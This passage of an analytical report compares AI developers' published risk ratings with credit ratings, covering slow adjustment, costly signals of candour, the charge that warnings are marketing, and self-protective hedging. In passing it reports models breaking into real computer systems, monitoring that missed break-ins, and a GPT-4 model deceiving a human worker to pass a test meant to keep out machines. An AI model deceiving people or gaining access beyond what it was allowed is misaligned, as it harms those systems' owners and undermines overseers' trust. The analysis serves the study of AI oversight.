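The agencies say that investors want stable grades. An investor who has to sell bonds after a downgrade and buy them back after an upgrade pays for both trades. If many investors have to sell at once, they can turn a company's temporary difficulty into a crisis. Agencies also worry that quickly reversing a change will make them look incompetent. In January 2002 Moody's considered changing its grades faster, but dropped the idea after consulting investors, companies and financial authorities.

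Investors have disagreed in surveys. In one from 1998, 70 per cent wanted ratings to reflect recent changes in risk even if those changes were likely to reverse within a year. Kiff, Kisser and Schumacher, in *Rating Through-the-Cycle*, also found that rating through the cycle can lead to sudden large downgrades, because agencies put off changes until the problem is too big to ignore. Greece's downgrades roughly followed this pattern.

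The argument for keeping ratings stable is weaker for AI. A company's temporary difficulty may not matter to a lender who can wait for it to recover, because the lender may still get all the money back. But a catastrophe during a temporary rise in AI risk would be just as bad as one during a permanent rise. Developers could reasonably avoid changing a rating over every odd test result, but the rating should still reflect a danger that they expect to fix in three months.

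### A test for slow adjustment

An observer can detect slow adjustment from a series of forecasts of the same quantity, without knowing what the forecaster privately believes. Earlier changes should not predict which way the next one will go, on average, because a forecaster who expects to raise an estimate next month already has a reason to raise it now.

Suppose a developer estimates several times during 2026 how likely its models are to cause a serious incident in 2027. In January its estimate is 4 per cent. A test in the spring has a one in four chance of a bad result, which would raise the estimate to 10 per cent, and a three in four chance of a good one, which would lower it to 2 per cent. The expected estimate after the test is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2, or 4 per cent, so the January estimate already takes the test into account.

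Now suppose the result is bad, and the developer learns nothing else that year. A prompt forecaster would go straight to 10 per cent and stay there. A slow one might go only halfway from its last published figure each time:

| Forecast | Estimate based on all the evidence | What the slow forecaster publishes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4% | 4% | |
| April | 10% | 7% | +3 points |
| July | 10% | 8.5% | +1.5 points |
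| October | 10% | 9.25% | +0.75 points |

Anyone who knew this habit could have predicted the last two rises in April. But three rises in a row don't prove slowness. If rises and falls were equally likely, one in eight series from honest raters would begin that way. Testing for slowness requires many series, to see whether each change tends to go in the same direction as the one before it.

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, applied this test to forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices. In 50 of 51 tests, forecast revisions tended to go in the same direction as earlier ones. Slow adjustment is evidently common even among forecasters who have no issuer to please, so finding it in an AI developer's ratings would not by itself show that the developer was hiding anything.

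### The obstacle for AI

The test works only if the forecasts are about the same thing. In the 1985 version of his paper, Nordhaus distinguished repeated forecasts of one event from a series of forecasts of different events. AI risk ratings are the second kind, because each risk report covers the models the developer has at the time, which are usually more capable than those in the last report.

Suppose each of a developer's new models is more dangerous than the last, so that the true risk from its models is 0.1 per cent at the time of its first report, 0.2 at the second, 0.4 at the third and 0.8 at the fourth. If the developer publishes exactly these figures, it has updated promptly every time, but its ratings rise as predictably as a slow forecaster's. Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" after several reports could therefore reflect delay, more dangerous models, or both.

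For the test to be usable, developers would have to publish probabilities and return to the same question repeatedly. A developer could re-rate an old model in every report, under the conditions of its original release. It would then have to attribute any change in the rating to new evidence, because the model and the conditions would be the same. It could also forecast events that happen often enough to count, such as how many times its models will gain unauthorised access to real systems next year. Or it could publish the probability that its rating in a particular future report will be "low" or higher, and update that probability every month.

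Anthropic's correction of its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons comes closest to this kind of evidence, because the company twice judged the risk as of the same date. But a single correction, made after the gap in its filters was discovered, is little evidence of whether the company is usually slow.

The test also needs a lot of data. *Rational expectations and fixed event forecasts*, a Bank of England study, used forecasts of seven inflation figures, typically with 23 monthly forecasts of each. If successive changes in a developer's forecasts had a correlation of 0.5, researchers would need about 29 pairs of successive changes for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation at the usual significance level. A developer that rated four threats three times a year would produce 12 new pairs a year, so collecting enough would take roughly two and a half years once the first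 pairs were available.

Detecting whether an AI developer is a slow or lenient rater would probably take longer than the number of rating changes suggests, because one incident can change several ratings at once, and those changes provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (1997) suggests combining forecasts of different events when there are only a few forecasts of each event. Researchers could combine ratings from several developers in this way if more developers published them.

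### Where the comparison breaks

Losing one client usually makes little difference to a credit agency's revenue. Moody's earned about $1.8 billion from ratings in 2007, while the fee for rating a $200 million ten-year bond was about $80,000 to $100,000. Agencies had more to fear from losing the banks that arranged subprime mortgage securities, since 12 of them accounted for 80 per cent of the deals in one regulator's sample. An AI developer that rates its own risks is an extreme case, because it is its own only client and cannot drop itself.

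A developer has a worse conflict of interest than a credit agency, but it also knows more about what it is rating, so its ratings could be better informed. It can test its own models and read its own logs. Credit agencies did not have to check the loans behind mortgage securities, and when one agency reviewed 45 loan files, it found signs of fraud or misrepresentation in almost all of them.

AI risk ratings also have no record of defaults to be scored against. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, an agency loses by lying only if a default follows. If the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1 per cent instead of 20 per cent, the expected loss from lying in the first example falls from 18 to 0.09, so almost any gain would outweigh it. Elamin (2012), in *Believe Only What You See*, similarly concluded that an agency has no lasting reason to reveal what it knows if investors can never verify its ratings.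 It does have a reason if they can sometimes check, which Elamin thinks is why agencies did better with ordinary bonds than with structured products.

A rater that wants to look accurate may ignore its own evidence. Jeon and Lovo describe a model by Mariano in which an agency is unsure of its information and wants to be right. If default is very unlikely to begin with, the agency gives a good grade regardless of its information, because that grade will probably be correct. A developer that always rates its risk "very low" would likewise seem right nearly every year.

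Finally, there are very few AI ratings to study. Altman and Rijken had data on 1,629 borrowers, followed for an average of 27 quarters. Anthropic's company-wide reports of February and August 2026 contain only eight ratings between them.

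## When an upward revision is a credible sign of candour

People tend to think better of a developer that volunteers bad news about its own models. But the announcement is good evidence of candour only if a developer with more to hide would have found it harder to make. Thezvi credited Anthropic for its August 2026 report only on the assumption that the company was not leaving out the worst of what it knew. Other commentators argued that year that AI companies talk about danger because it helps sales.

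### What makes a signal informative

A costly signal is an act that conveys information because it costs an honest or careful sender less than one who would fake it. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) used the idea to explain how education could help employers choose between applicants even if it taught the applicants nothing useful. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, and the employer cannot tell them apart. Any amount of education costs the workers worth 2 half as much as the others.

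Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Better workers pay 0.75 for the education and keep 1.25, more than the 1 they would get without it. Other workers would pay 1.5 and keep only 0.5, so they go without it. Employers then find that the educated workers are the better ones and keep paying them more.

Expense alone would not produce this result. Spence pointed out that if education cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it. Signalling can also be wasteful. If four workers in five are the better kind and nobody studies, employers pay everyone the average, 1.8, so even the better workers would be better off without signalling.

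Suppose one AI developer is careful and another is careless. Raising its risk rating exposes a developer to questions from reviewers, staff and legislators, and the careless developer has more to fear from the answers. Suppose the resulting harm is 4 units for the careful developer and 12 for the careless one, and either would gain 8 units from observers' trust if they believed it was careful. Raising its rating would leave the careful developer 4 units better off and the careless one 4 units worse off, so only the careful one does it, and observers are right to trust it. If the harm were 6 units for each developer, both would raise their ratings, and if it were 10, neither would.

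Suppose that talk of danger also makes a developer's models sound powerful, and that this advertising is worth 6 to each developer. The net cost of raising a rating falls to minus 2 for the careful developer and 6 for the careless one. Both figures are below 8, so both developers raise their ratings, and an observer can no longer tell them apart. This is called pooling, and it happens even though the careful developer is sincere. Spence allowed for such side benefits in a footnote, noting that education may also bring status, for example, which a worker will count along with the wage.

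Observers might eventually notice and stop rewarding a rise with trust worth 8. If they start out thinking that half of all developers are careful, a rise that every developer makes earns trust worth only 4, and a careless developer would lose 2 by making one. In the long run, careless developers would raise their ratings about one time in three, and a rise would increase observers' estimate of the chance that a developer is careful from 50 to 75 per cent. The signal would then be weaker, and it would disappear if the advertising were worth 8 or more.

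Raising a risk rating could also be easier for a careless developer, which can change the rating and carry on as before, than for one that takes its ratings seriously and may feel obliged to slow down. Observers who rewarded upward revisions would then favour the careless developer.

Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" brought no new duties, so any other developer could probably have made the same change about as easily. Anthropic also let its own staff and METR read more than the public could, which is better evidence of candour because a developer with worse secrets would have risked more by doing so.

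### The charge that danger is marketing

People who make this charge usually start with GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI held back in 2019 for fear of misuse and released within months. TechFeed recounts the episode in its summary of a BBC article by Thomas Germain, who remarked that McDonald's never announces a burger too delicious to serve ethically. In April 2026 Anthropic cited the "large increase in capabilities" of Claude Mythos Preview as its reason for not releasing the model generally. An article for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute described this as the latest case of an old corporate tactic of spreading fear to fend off regulators.

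Critics disagree about what the companies are supposed to gain. Olson (2026), in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch" and notes that executives have moved on from warning of human extinction to warning of mass unemployment. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), thinks the main audience is investors, because a machine that could destroy humanity sounds worth a large share of society's resources. The linguist Emily Bender, quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), sees "unsubstantiated claims of power" that draw attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers.

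Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that AI companies protect themselves by filling the debate with talk of future dangers. He contrasts this with American cigarette makers, who agreed in 1953 to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research.

Serazio (2026) gives the most careful version of this argument in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. He accepts that the risks may be real and that the people warning of them may be sincere. But he argues that their warnings help sell the product, whether or not they intend this, because a technology that could end civilization can presumably also handle everyday office tasks.

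Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replied that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10 per cent or higher. Alexander also showed that company leaders held these views before they had companies. Dario Amodei, for example, was debating the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology.

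Some of Alexander's examples are costly signals in Spence's sense. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Someone who privately thought the danger was hype would have found it much harder to risk that money. Alexander also cites Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried, so a founder can evidently raise money without predicting disaster.

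Alexander's reply is a good answer to the claim that the warnings are insincere, but Serazio had already granted that they might be sincere. In the numerical example, the careful developer is honest, yet its signal is not credible because a careless rival can benefit from saying the same thing. Amodei's record before he ran a company is therefore a reason to believe him, but it does not help an observer judge a higher rating from a developer whose leaders have no such record.

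Outsiders also have trouble telling hype from early knowledge. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says this is because the big developers work with new models weeks before the public sees them and have early data on future models months ahead. A true warning about an unreleased model will sound exaggerated to anyone who has used only the released ones.

### Whether the warnings paid

Investors valued Anthropic more highly after the Mythos warning in April 2026 than before it. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, they valued the company at $380 billion in February and $965 billion in May. The May figure includes $65 billion of new investment. Excluding that, the valuation was $900 billion, about 2.4 times the February figure.

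But Anthropic announced a much stronger model and warned about it at the same time, and investors would have paid more because of the stronger model anyway. Isolating the effect of the warning would require a developer that released a similar model around the same time without warning of its dangers. OpenAI, worth about $852 billion at the time, can't serve as that comparison because it had also been warning of danger for years.

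Some people with money at stake seem to have thought the warnings would hurt the share price. In June 2026, The State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* reported that the companies' bankers wanted the frightening language toned down before the shares went on sale. If fear reliably raised the price, the bankers would have had little reason to discourage it. They may have distinguished between private investors, who like the idea of a world-changing technology, and the wider public, who would be exposed to its liabilities as shareholders.

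The effect on customers is also unclear. Fortune (2026) suggested that Amodei's frankness about danger might be turning users against Anthropic. The company had run a television advertisement that showed a burning house and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether AI could be trusted. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he had thought it was satire. Amodei, quoted in Willison (2026), denied that warnings from AI leaders were the main reason the public disliked AI, and blamed a distrust of companies and governments that goes back decades. Fortune and Amodei disagree about how much harm the warnings do, but neither suggests that the warnings win over the general public.

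Anthropic's warnings about its own models also haven't protected it from government restrictions. In June 2026 the US government placed Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under an export-control directive, which The National CIO Review (2026) described as the first use of export control law on a commercial AI model at scale. Nobody has shown that the company's warnings prompted the directive, but a developer that tells officials its models are dangerous can expect that they might act on it.

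Anthropic had also been in a dispute with the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that other companies stop doing business with it, and several defence contractors began switching to other suppliers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. The most visible government actions in 2026 therefore went against Anthropic, the company best known for its warnings, though warnings may still shape regulation in ways that favour large developers over small ones, as some critics suspect.

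### Dangerous because it is able, or because it disobeys

Most of the warnings that critics call marketing are about capability. Developers warned that GPT-2 wrote too convincingly and that Mythos Preview was too good at finding security flaws. Such warnings may make customers want a model more. A misalignment rating is less flattering because it concerns the risk that a model will not do what its owner wants.

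In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport accuses developers of "doom trolling". He imagines Ford publishing a glossy paper about its fear that its pickup trucks may burst into flames, and regretting that it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. Newport meant this as an attack on the companies, but his example also weakens the charge that warnings about misalignment are marketing, because buyers who might be impressed by a dangerously fast truck still wouldn't want one that catches fire.

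The earlier example shows how much this matters. With the same costs of 4 and 12, and trust worth 8, the outcome depends on what the warning does for sales:

| Effect of the warning on sales | Net cost to the careful developer | Net cost to the careless developer | Who raises the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of 6 | −2 | 6 | Both |
| Gain of 2 | 2 | 10 | Only the careful one |
| Loss of 2 | 6 | 14 | Only the careful one |
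| Loss of 6 | 10 | 18 | Neither |

A higher rating separates the two developers only if its effect on sales is between a loss of 4 and a gain of 4. If the gain were larger, the other developer would copy the honest one, and if the loss were larger, even the honest developer would not raise its rating.

Misbehaviour can also make a model look good. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) revisits a story in OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, in which the model tricks a human worker into solving a test meant to keep out machines. OpenAI left out the human prompts and interventions that had helped the model. The magazine called stories like this "the best advertising money can't buy", because a model that can deceive people sounds clever.

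Anthropic's misalignment rating rose after its models had broken into real computer systems. The break-ins showed that the models were good at hacking as well as unreliable. Axios also mentioned both the higher rating and the stronger, unreleased "Model 2" in the same headline. A reader could easily have come away thinking mainly that Anthropic was ahead.

Anthropic also raised its rating for automated research, but this is weaker evidence of candour than the higher misalignment rating. It implies that the models are getting closer to doing the work of expensive researchers, which many customers would pay for. The company did have other reasons to raise it, including its failing tests and METR's criticism.

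### Different costs for different acts

A developer revising its rating upward can do more than change a word. Political scientists have worked out how the form of a cost affects a signal, mostly by studying how governments make threats believable. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) described how a leader can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, or tie their own hands with a public commitment, so that voters will punish them for backing down. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and on average they do better by tying their hands.

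Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more mechanisms. Installment costs fall due later whatever happens, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. A sender pays reducible costs at once but can recover some of them by keeping its word. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied all four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), published by the research centre CSET. They counted public promises to test models as tied hands, and long-term checks on AI systems as installment costs.

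Threats differ from reassurance in one important way. A government that fully intends to fight loses little by promising to, whereas a developer that wants to prove it is careful usually has to give something up even if it is honest. Four things it might do are listed here from the hardest to fake to the easiest:

| Act | When the developer pays | How a less careful developer could fake it |
|---|---|---|
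| Commitment that outsiders can enforce | Later, if it breaks its word | By accepting a penalty it expects to pay |
| Detailed admission of a past error | Now, and again if people go looking for more | By confessing to something minor |
| Delayed release | Now, in lost sales | By announcing a delay it needed anyway |
| Bare change of word | Now, in bad publicity | By changing the word |

In August, the change of word brought Anthropic some unfavourable headlines. Quek's experiments suggest that such a small sacrifice earns very little credibility. Whether the signal involved sunk costs, installment costs or tied hands, participants found one that required a small sacrifice no more credible than one that required none, and became more trusting only when the sacrifice was large. They were judging international threats, so the result may not carry over exactly to readers of risk reports. Anthropic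 reduced its sacrifice further by adding that its arguments probably supported the old rating, but a company raising its rating for publicity would be unlikely to add that.

OpenAI gave up sales when it slowed the release of Astra, but outsiders could not see how many. If a finished model would earn 10 a month, a developer that holds it back for two months loses 20. A rival whose model needs two more months of work loses nothing by waiting, and can call the wait a precaution. The developer may also recover some of the 20 later if the delay makes customers keener, as the critics of the GPT-2 release would expect. If an outside reviewer could confirm that the model was ready, a precautionary delay would be much harder to fake than an admission.

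Withholding a model altogether is just as ambiguous. Thezvi suggested several good reasons for Anthropic to keep Model 2 to itself: the model might be too dangerous, its release might spur on competitors, or Anthropic might have built it for specialised internal work. Anthropic did not claim credit for restraint.

Anthropic's correction of its February rating for biological weapons is stronger evidence of candour than its higher rating for misalignment, because it included details that a company would not choose for marketing. According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote in a footnote that before April 2026 someone seeking a biological weapon could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a role testing the models' safeguards would have been enough. It also disclosed that contractors with a stolen access key could have used Mythos Preview for about two weeks without the biological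 filters.

These are statements of fact, and employees or vendors could contradict them if they were false. A careless developer would also have more to lose by making them, since admitting one problem encourages people to look for others. Such a developer could still confess to something embarrassing to hide something worse. Mythos 5 argued that Anthropic could have published an abstract account of the incident it redacted, and that the public record was "poorer for its absence". An observer cannot tell how that incident compares with the ones Anthropic described.

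A developer might make a binding promise to stop training larger models if its rating reached a certain level. Such a promise is easy to make for a developer that intends to keep it and risky for one that doesn't, which is the difference Spence's argument requires. But the risk exists only if someone else can enforce the promise. Thezvi doubts that promises of this kind bind AI developers. Tech Trenches makes a similar complaint about Anthropic, which removed a founding safety promise from its policy in February 2026, the month it raised $30 billion. The article concedes that the reasoning was sound and that nobody had to lie.

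A developer gives up nothing when it makes a promise it can withdraw, so such a promise belongs at the bottom of the table with the change in the rating's wording. Anthropic attached no new promise of either kind to its August rating.

CSET also warned that signals sent together can contradict one another. In August Anthropic raised its rating, defended the old one and carried on at much the same pace. Together, these actions did not send a single message about how worried the company was.

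### How audiences treat volunteered bad news

An audience may punish even a credible signal of candour. Product recalls offer some evidence, because a company that recalls its goods is announcing that they may be dangerous. In *Does a Firm's Product-Recall Strategy Affect Its Financial Value?*, Chen, Ganesan and Liu (2009) found that share prices fell further for companies that acted early than for companies that held off. They suggested that investors took a prompt recall as a sign that the company expected heavy losses. In China, however, investors were harder on companies that delayed.

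Research by Yan Liu and Venkatesh Shankar, summarised by Texas A&M (2017), found that recalls did less long-term damage to shareholders when the company started them voluntarily and then worked to repair the harm. But Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) note in a review of the field that managers may suppress voluntary recalls because they fear looking incompetent and damaging their careers.

If risk ratings work the same way, Anthropic should have expected the August revision to hurt its reputation at first and help it later, as long as people saw it fix what had gone wrong. But a recall takes the dangerous product away from customers. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating and kept its models in use, so people had less reason to feel safer afterwards. OpenAI's decision to slow Astra is closer to a recall, although it came before the product had reached anyone.

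Psychologists have tested whether it helps to disclose damaging information first, a tactic that lawyers call stealing thunder. Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993), in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, gave students different versions of a simulated trial. A damaging fact about the defendant did less harm when the defence lawyer raised it first than when the prosecutor did, apparently because the students then found the defence more credible. Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005), in *Stealing Thunder*, found a similar gain in credibility for organisations that broke the news of their own crises.

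The incidents behind Anthropic's misalignment rating were already public, so it was too late for the company to present the facts in its own way and take whatever credit there was for coming forward. It could do both with the missing biological filters, which no outsider had reported.

Confessing first also seems to work only on people who do not see it as a tactic. In *Stealing Thunder as a Courtroom Tactic Revisited*, Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003) had the opposing lawyer tell mock jurors that the defence had revealed the bad news on purpose to win them over, and the benefit disappeared. Critics who describe every warning from an AI company as marketing tell the public much the same thing. If the public believes them, a careful developer will get no more credit for an honest upward revision than a careless developer would get for a cynical one, and will have one less reason to make it.

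## When a cautious rating protects the rater

A developer that doesn't want to advertise its models may still have a selfish reason to raise its risk rating. If an incident follows, it can say it warned people. In the two-rating model, a warning saved the developer 60 units when an incident happened, whether or not the higher rating was accurate.

Strategic hedging means choosing a higher risk rating than the evidence supports in order to limit later blame. Honest caution also leads to higher ratings, but only because doubts about the evidence count as evidence. The developer that lost confidence in its own argument ended up with an estimate of 0.25 per cent, above its 0.1 per cent threshold, so "low" was the correct rating. It would have been hedging if it had estimated 0.04 per cent and published "low" because its lawyers were worried about the next incident. Outsiders would see the same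 rating in both cases, and probably the same explanation.

### When it is right to aim high

A forecast can be deliberately too high and still be honest. In *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, Christoffersen and Diebold (1997) worked out how to forecast when errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other. In one of their cases, each unit of underestimate adds a loss of *a* and each unit of overestimate adds a loss of *b*. The best forecast is then the number with a probability of *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*) of being at least as high as the outcome.

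Suppose a developer forecasts how many times its models will gain unauthorised access to outside systems next year, and other organisations use the forecast to decide how many incidents to prepare for. The developer's central estimate is 20. If an incident that catches these organisations unprepared costs them four times as much as preparing for one that never comes, the developer should give them a number it thinks has an 80 per cent chance of being high enough. That number is about 24 if the developer's uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, and about 28 if the standard deviation is 10.

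The margin therefore grows with the forecaster's uncertainty. Christoffersen and Diebold also considered a case where the penalty for underestimates rises roughly exponentially with their size. In that case, the margin grows with the square of the standard deviation, so doubling the standard deviation quadruples the margin.

The margin should also shrink when the uncertainty does. Suppose the developer gets used to adding 4.2 to its estimate, and better tests then reduce the standard deviation from 5 to 1. If each point of underestimation adds 4 to the loss and each point of overestimation adds 1, the best margin is now about 0.8, which leads to an average loss of 1.4. The average loss is 2.0 with no margin and 4.2 with the old one. Christoffersen and Diebold similarly found that a margin suited to average conditions can be worse than no margin when uncertainty is unusually low.

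The arithmetic is the same no matter whose losses *a* and *b* are. A developer that expects four times as much blame for an underestimate as for an overestimate would publish the same 24. It can avoid misleading anyone by publishing both a central estimate of 20 and a planning figure of 24. If it publishes only the 24, a reader who mistakes this for the central estimate and adds a margin of 4 will prepare for 28. Readers who lose more from false alarms than from surprises also need the central estimate, because they should plan for fewer than 20.

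Correcting for a test that tends to give low scores is different, because it makes the central estimate more accurate. The blog post *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* gives examples. Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research ability rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to give the model several attempts. On one set of cybersecurity tests, a Meta model's score rose from 5 to 100 per cent when other researchers ran the tests with better methods. A developer that knows its tests tend to give low scores should raise its estimate even if underestimates and overestimates do equal harm.

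### How to recognise hedging

One way to look for hedging is to check whether safeguards change along with the rating. A developer that has become more worried would normally monitor its models more closely, restrict access or delay a release. If it does nothing, it may have written the new rating mainly for people who will look it up after an incident. But it may instead have strengthened its safeguards before publishing the rating, or it may think that a "low" risk is still acceptable.

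Readers can also ask what evidence would bring the rating back down. According to the same blog post, developers seldom say what results would change their minds. OpenAI, for example, argued that its models lacked dangerous cyber capabilities because they did not solve enough professional-level hacking challenges. Its Deep Research system had solved 70 per cent of them, and OpenAI did not say what score would be enough. The post criticises reassuring judgements, but a cautious one has the same defect if no result could overturn it.

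A developer that raises its risk rating should give specific reasons. Outsiders can check a claim such as "Our monitoring missed three break-ins", and it suggests what the developer needs to fix before it can lower the rating. "The environment is increasingly uncertain" would be true in any year, so it doesn't explain the rise. However, a developer that raises its rating to protect itself can usually find a recent incident to cite, and an honest developer may have to be vague about a security flaw it hasn't yet fixed.

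A hedging developer could pass any one of these tests fairly easily, but passing all of them would be harder because it would have to pay for safeguards it thought unnecessary and name the conditions under which it would lower the rating that protects it.

### What readers lose

Hedging makes a rise in a developer's risk rating less informative. For example, suppose the risk is elevated at the time of 10 of every 100 risk reports. A selective developer raises its rating in 80 per cent of these cases and in 10 per cent of the rest, which makes 8 justified rises and 9 false alarms. A reader who sees a rise should therefore put the chance of elevated risk at 8 in 17, or about 47 per cent.

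A hedging developer raises its rating in 95 per cent of the dangerous cases and 60 per cent of the others. In every 100 reports, that produces 9.5 justified rises and 54 false alarms. A reader who sees a rise should put the chance of danger at only about 15 per cent, not much more than the 10 per cent they would have assumed without any report. But the policy works for the developer, because it fails to warn of a real danger in only one report in 200, compared with one in 50 for the selective developer.

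How much this matters depends on what readers can do with the warning. Suppose elevated risk costs a customer 100 unless the customer has taken precautions, which always work. Over 100 reports, a customer who understands each developer's habits would lose the following amounts in total:

| Cost of precautions each time | With no rating | With the selective developer's ratings | With the hedging developer's ratings |
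|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 540 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 500 | 285 | 368 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 177 |

Precautions that cost 20 are worth taking only if the chance of elevated risk is above 20 per cent. The customer therefore ignores the hedging developer and does no better than with no rating. A customer who mistakenly trusted the hedging developer's upward revisions as much as the selective developer's would lose 1,320 because of needless precautions.

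When precautions cost only 2, the hedging developer's ratings are more useful. If that developer leaves its rating unchanged, the chance of elevated risk is about 1.4 per cent, low enough for the customer to skip precautions. With the selective developer, the chance is still about 2.4 per cent, so the customer takes precautions every time. Hedging makes the higher rating less informative but the lower one more informative, which helps people whose precautions cost little and who need to know when they can safely stop.

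### Credit ratings after the Dodd-Frank Act

In July 2010, Congress carried out something close to an experiment in hedging when it passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which made credit rating agencies easier to sue and told regulators to stop relying on their ratings. Investors had previously needed to show that an agency knew its rating was false or recklessly disregarded its accuracy. Now they had to show only that it had knowingly or recklessly failed to make a reasonable investigation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, could also now suspend an agency's registration for a type of security if the agency's ratings were inaccurate.

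In practice these penalties discourage only overly favorable ratings. Investors may well sue if a bond with a good grade defaults, but they have little reason to sue because a company with a bad grade stayed solvent.

Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings*, asked whether the threat made agencies more accurate or merely more cautious. They compared 18,606 announcements about the bonds of non-financial US companies, made between January 2006 and the passage of the Act, with 8,019 from then until May 2012. They counted a false warning whenever an agency rated a bond below investment grade, the level that marks it as relatively safe, and the bond did not default within a year.

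They expected the strongest effects in industries where Fitch, the third-largest agency, had few customers. Moody's and S&P had less competition there, and so more future profit to protect. After adjusting for differences between the companies, they found:

| Change after the Act | All industries | Industries with the lowest Fitch share |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a grade below investment grade | 1.19 times as high | 2.27 times as high |
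| Odds of a false warning | 1.84 times as high | About 8.2 times as high |
| Average fall in bond prices after a downgrade | From 1.02% to 0.65% | From 1.49% to 0.40% |
| Average fall in share prices after a downgrade | From 2.46% to 1.25% | Smaller by 2.98 percentage points |

Investors responded to upgrades about as much as before. Dimitrov and colleagues concluded that agencies were giving lower grades to protect themselves, and that investors took less notice of downgrades because they knew this.

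In the unadjusted figures, the average grade instead improved by about 0.7 of a notch, and the share of announcements that were false warnings fell from 44.8 to 39.2 per cent, because the economy was recovering. The conclusion therefore depends on how well the researchers allowed for the improvement in companies' finances.

Their definition of a false warning is also harsh. A bond with a 3 per cent chance of defaulting within a year deserves a poor grade, yet that grade will count as a false warning 97 times out of 100. Allowing two years for a default did not change the results, but most poorly graded bonds survive two years as well. No bond in the sample defaulted within a year of receiving an investment grade, so stricter grading had no missed defaults to prevent and the study could not have found any benefit from caution.

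The recession is the most obvious rival explanation. Dimitrov and colleagues controlled for economic growth and share prices, and used the 2001 recession as a comparison. Agencies became stricter after that recession too, but not especially where they had the most to lose, and investors' response to downgrades did not weaken. The effect of Dodd-Frank on grades also grew as the bill came closer to passing, which suggests that the law contributed.

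Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, in *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, reached a different conclusion by treating the financial crisis as a separate period. They studied 1,180 downgrades between 2003 and 2014, and classed companies as simple or complex by whether they were in finance and how many lines of business and places of operation they had. Before the crisis, a downgrade lowered the bond prices of simple companies by about 0.5 per cent. During the crisis the fall was between 1.0 and 2.1 per cent, depending on how they defined a simple company, and after Dodd-Frank it was between 0.7 and 1.0 per cent. Downgrades after Dodd-Frank were therefore less informative than during the crisis but more informative than before it.

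This is a serious problem for Dimitrov and colleagues, whose "before" period included the whole crisis up to the passage of the Act. They also left out financial companies, so every company in their sample was simple by one of Jankowitsch and colleagues' measures. The crisis alone would explain why the effects were largest where Fitch was weakest only if it hit those industries especially hard. That is possible, because consumer durables, which include cars, had the lowest Fitch share in 2006.

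Francesca Toscano also thinks the Act improved credit ratings. She compared S&P, which issuers pay, with Egan-Jones, which investors pay (Mike Ilitch School of Business, *Francesca Toscano's article accepted for publication in corporate finance journal*). After the Act, S&P gave lower grades than Egan-Jones, particularly to companies that could bring it a lot of business. She judged S&P more accurate because it made fewer large changes and reversals, although an agency that is slow to change its grades would also do well on that measure.

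Toscano found lower grades than expected, as did Dimitrov and colleagues, so greater liability probably pushes raters towards caution. It is less clear whether it also makes their ratings less informative. Jankowitsch and colleagues found no improvement for complex companies, and suggest that investigating them properly was still too expensive to be worthwhile. If so, legal pressure may make AI developers rate more cautiously without assessing risk any better, because an AI model is probably harder to assess than a bank.

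### Advisers who fear looking biased

Raters may become too cautious even if nobody can sue them. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, imagined a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to fight racism. If she says so, a policymaker may suspect her of racism and ignore her later advice. She may therefore recommend affirmative action against her own judgement, even if all she wants is good policy. As a result, the policymaker will not fully believe a recommendation of affirmative action even when it is sincere.

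In Morris's model, an adviser with imperfect evidence gives a decision-maker one of two possible reports. A good adviser wants what the decision-maker wants, while a biased one always pushes in the same direction. Biased advisers give one of the reports more often, so giving it damages an adviser's reputation even if it turns out to be right.

Suppose readers think that half of all AI developers are honest and the other half are biased towards playing down danger. Dangerous and safe models are equally common, and a developer's evidence is right three times out of four. Honest developers report what their evidence suggests. Biased ones publish "very low" whenever their evidence is reassuring, and half the time when it is not. The probability that a developer is honest, which starts at 50 per cent, then changes as follows:

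| What the developer publishes | What readers learn later | Probability that the developer is honest |
|---|---|---|
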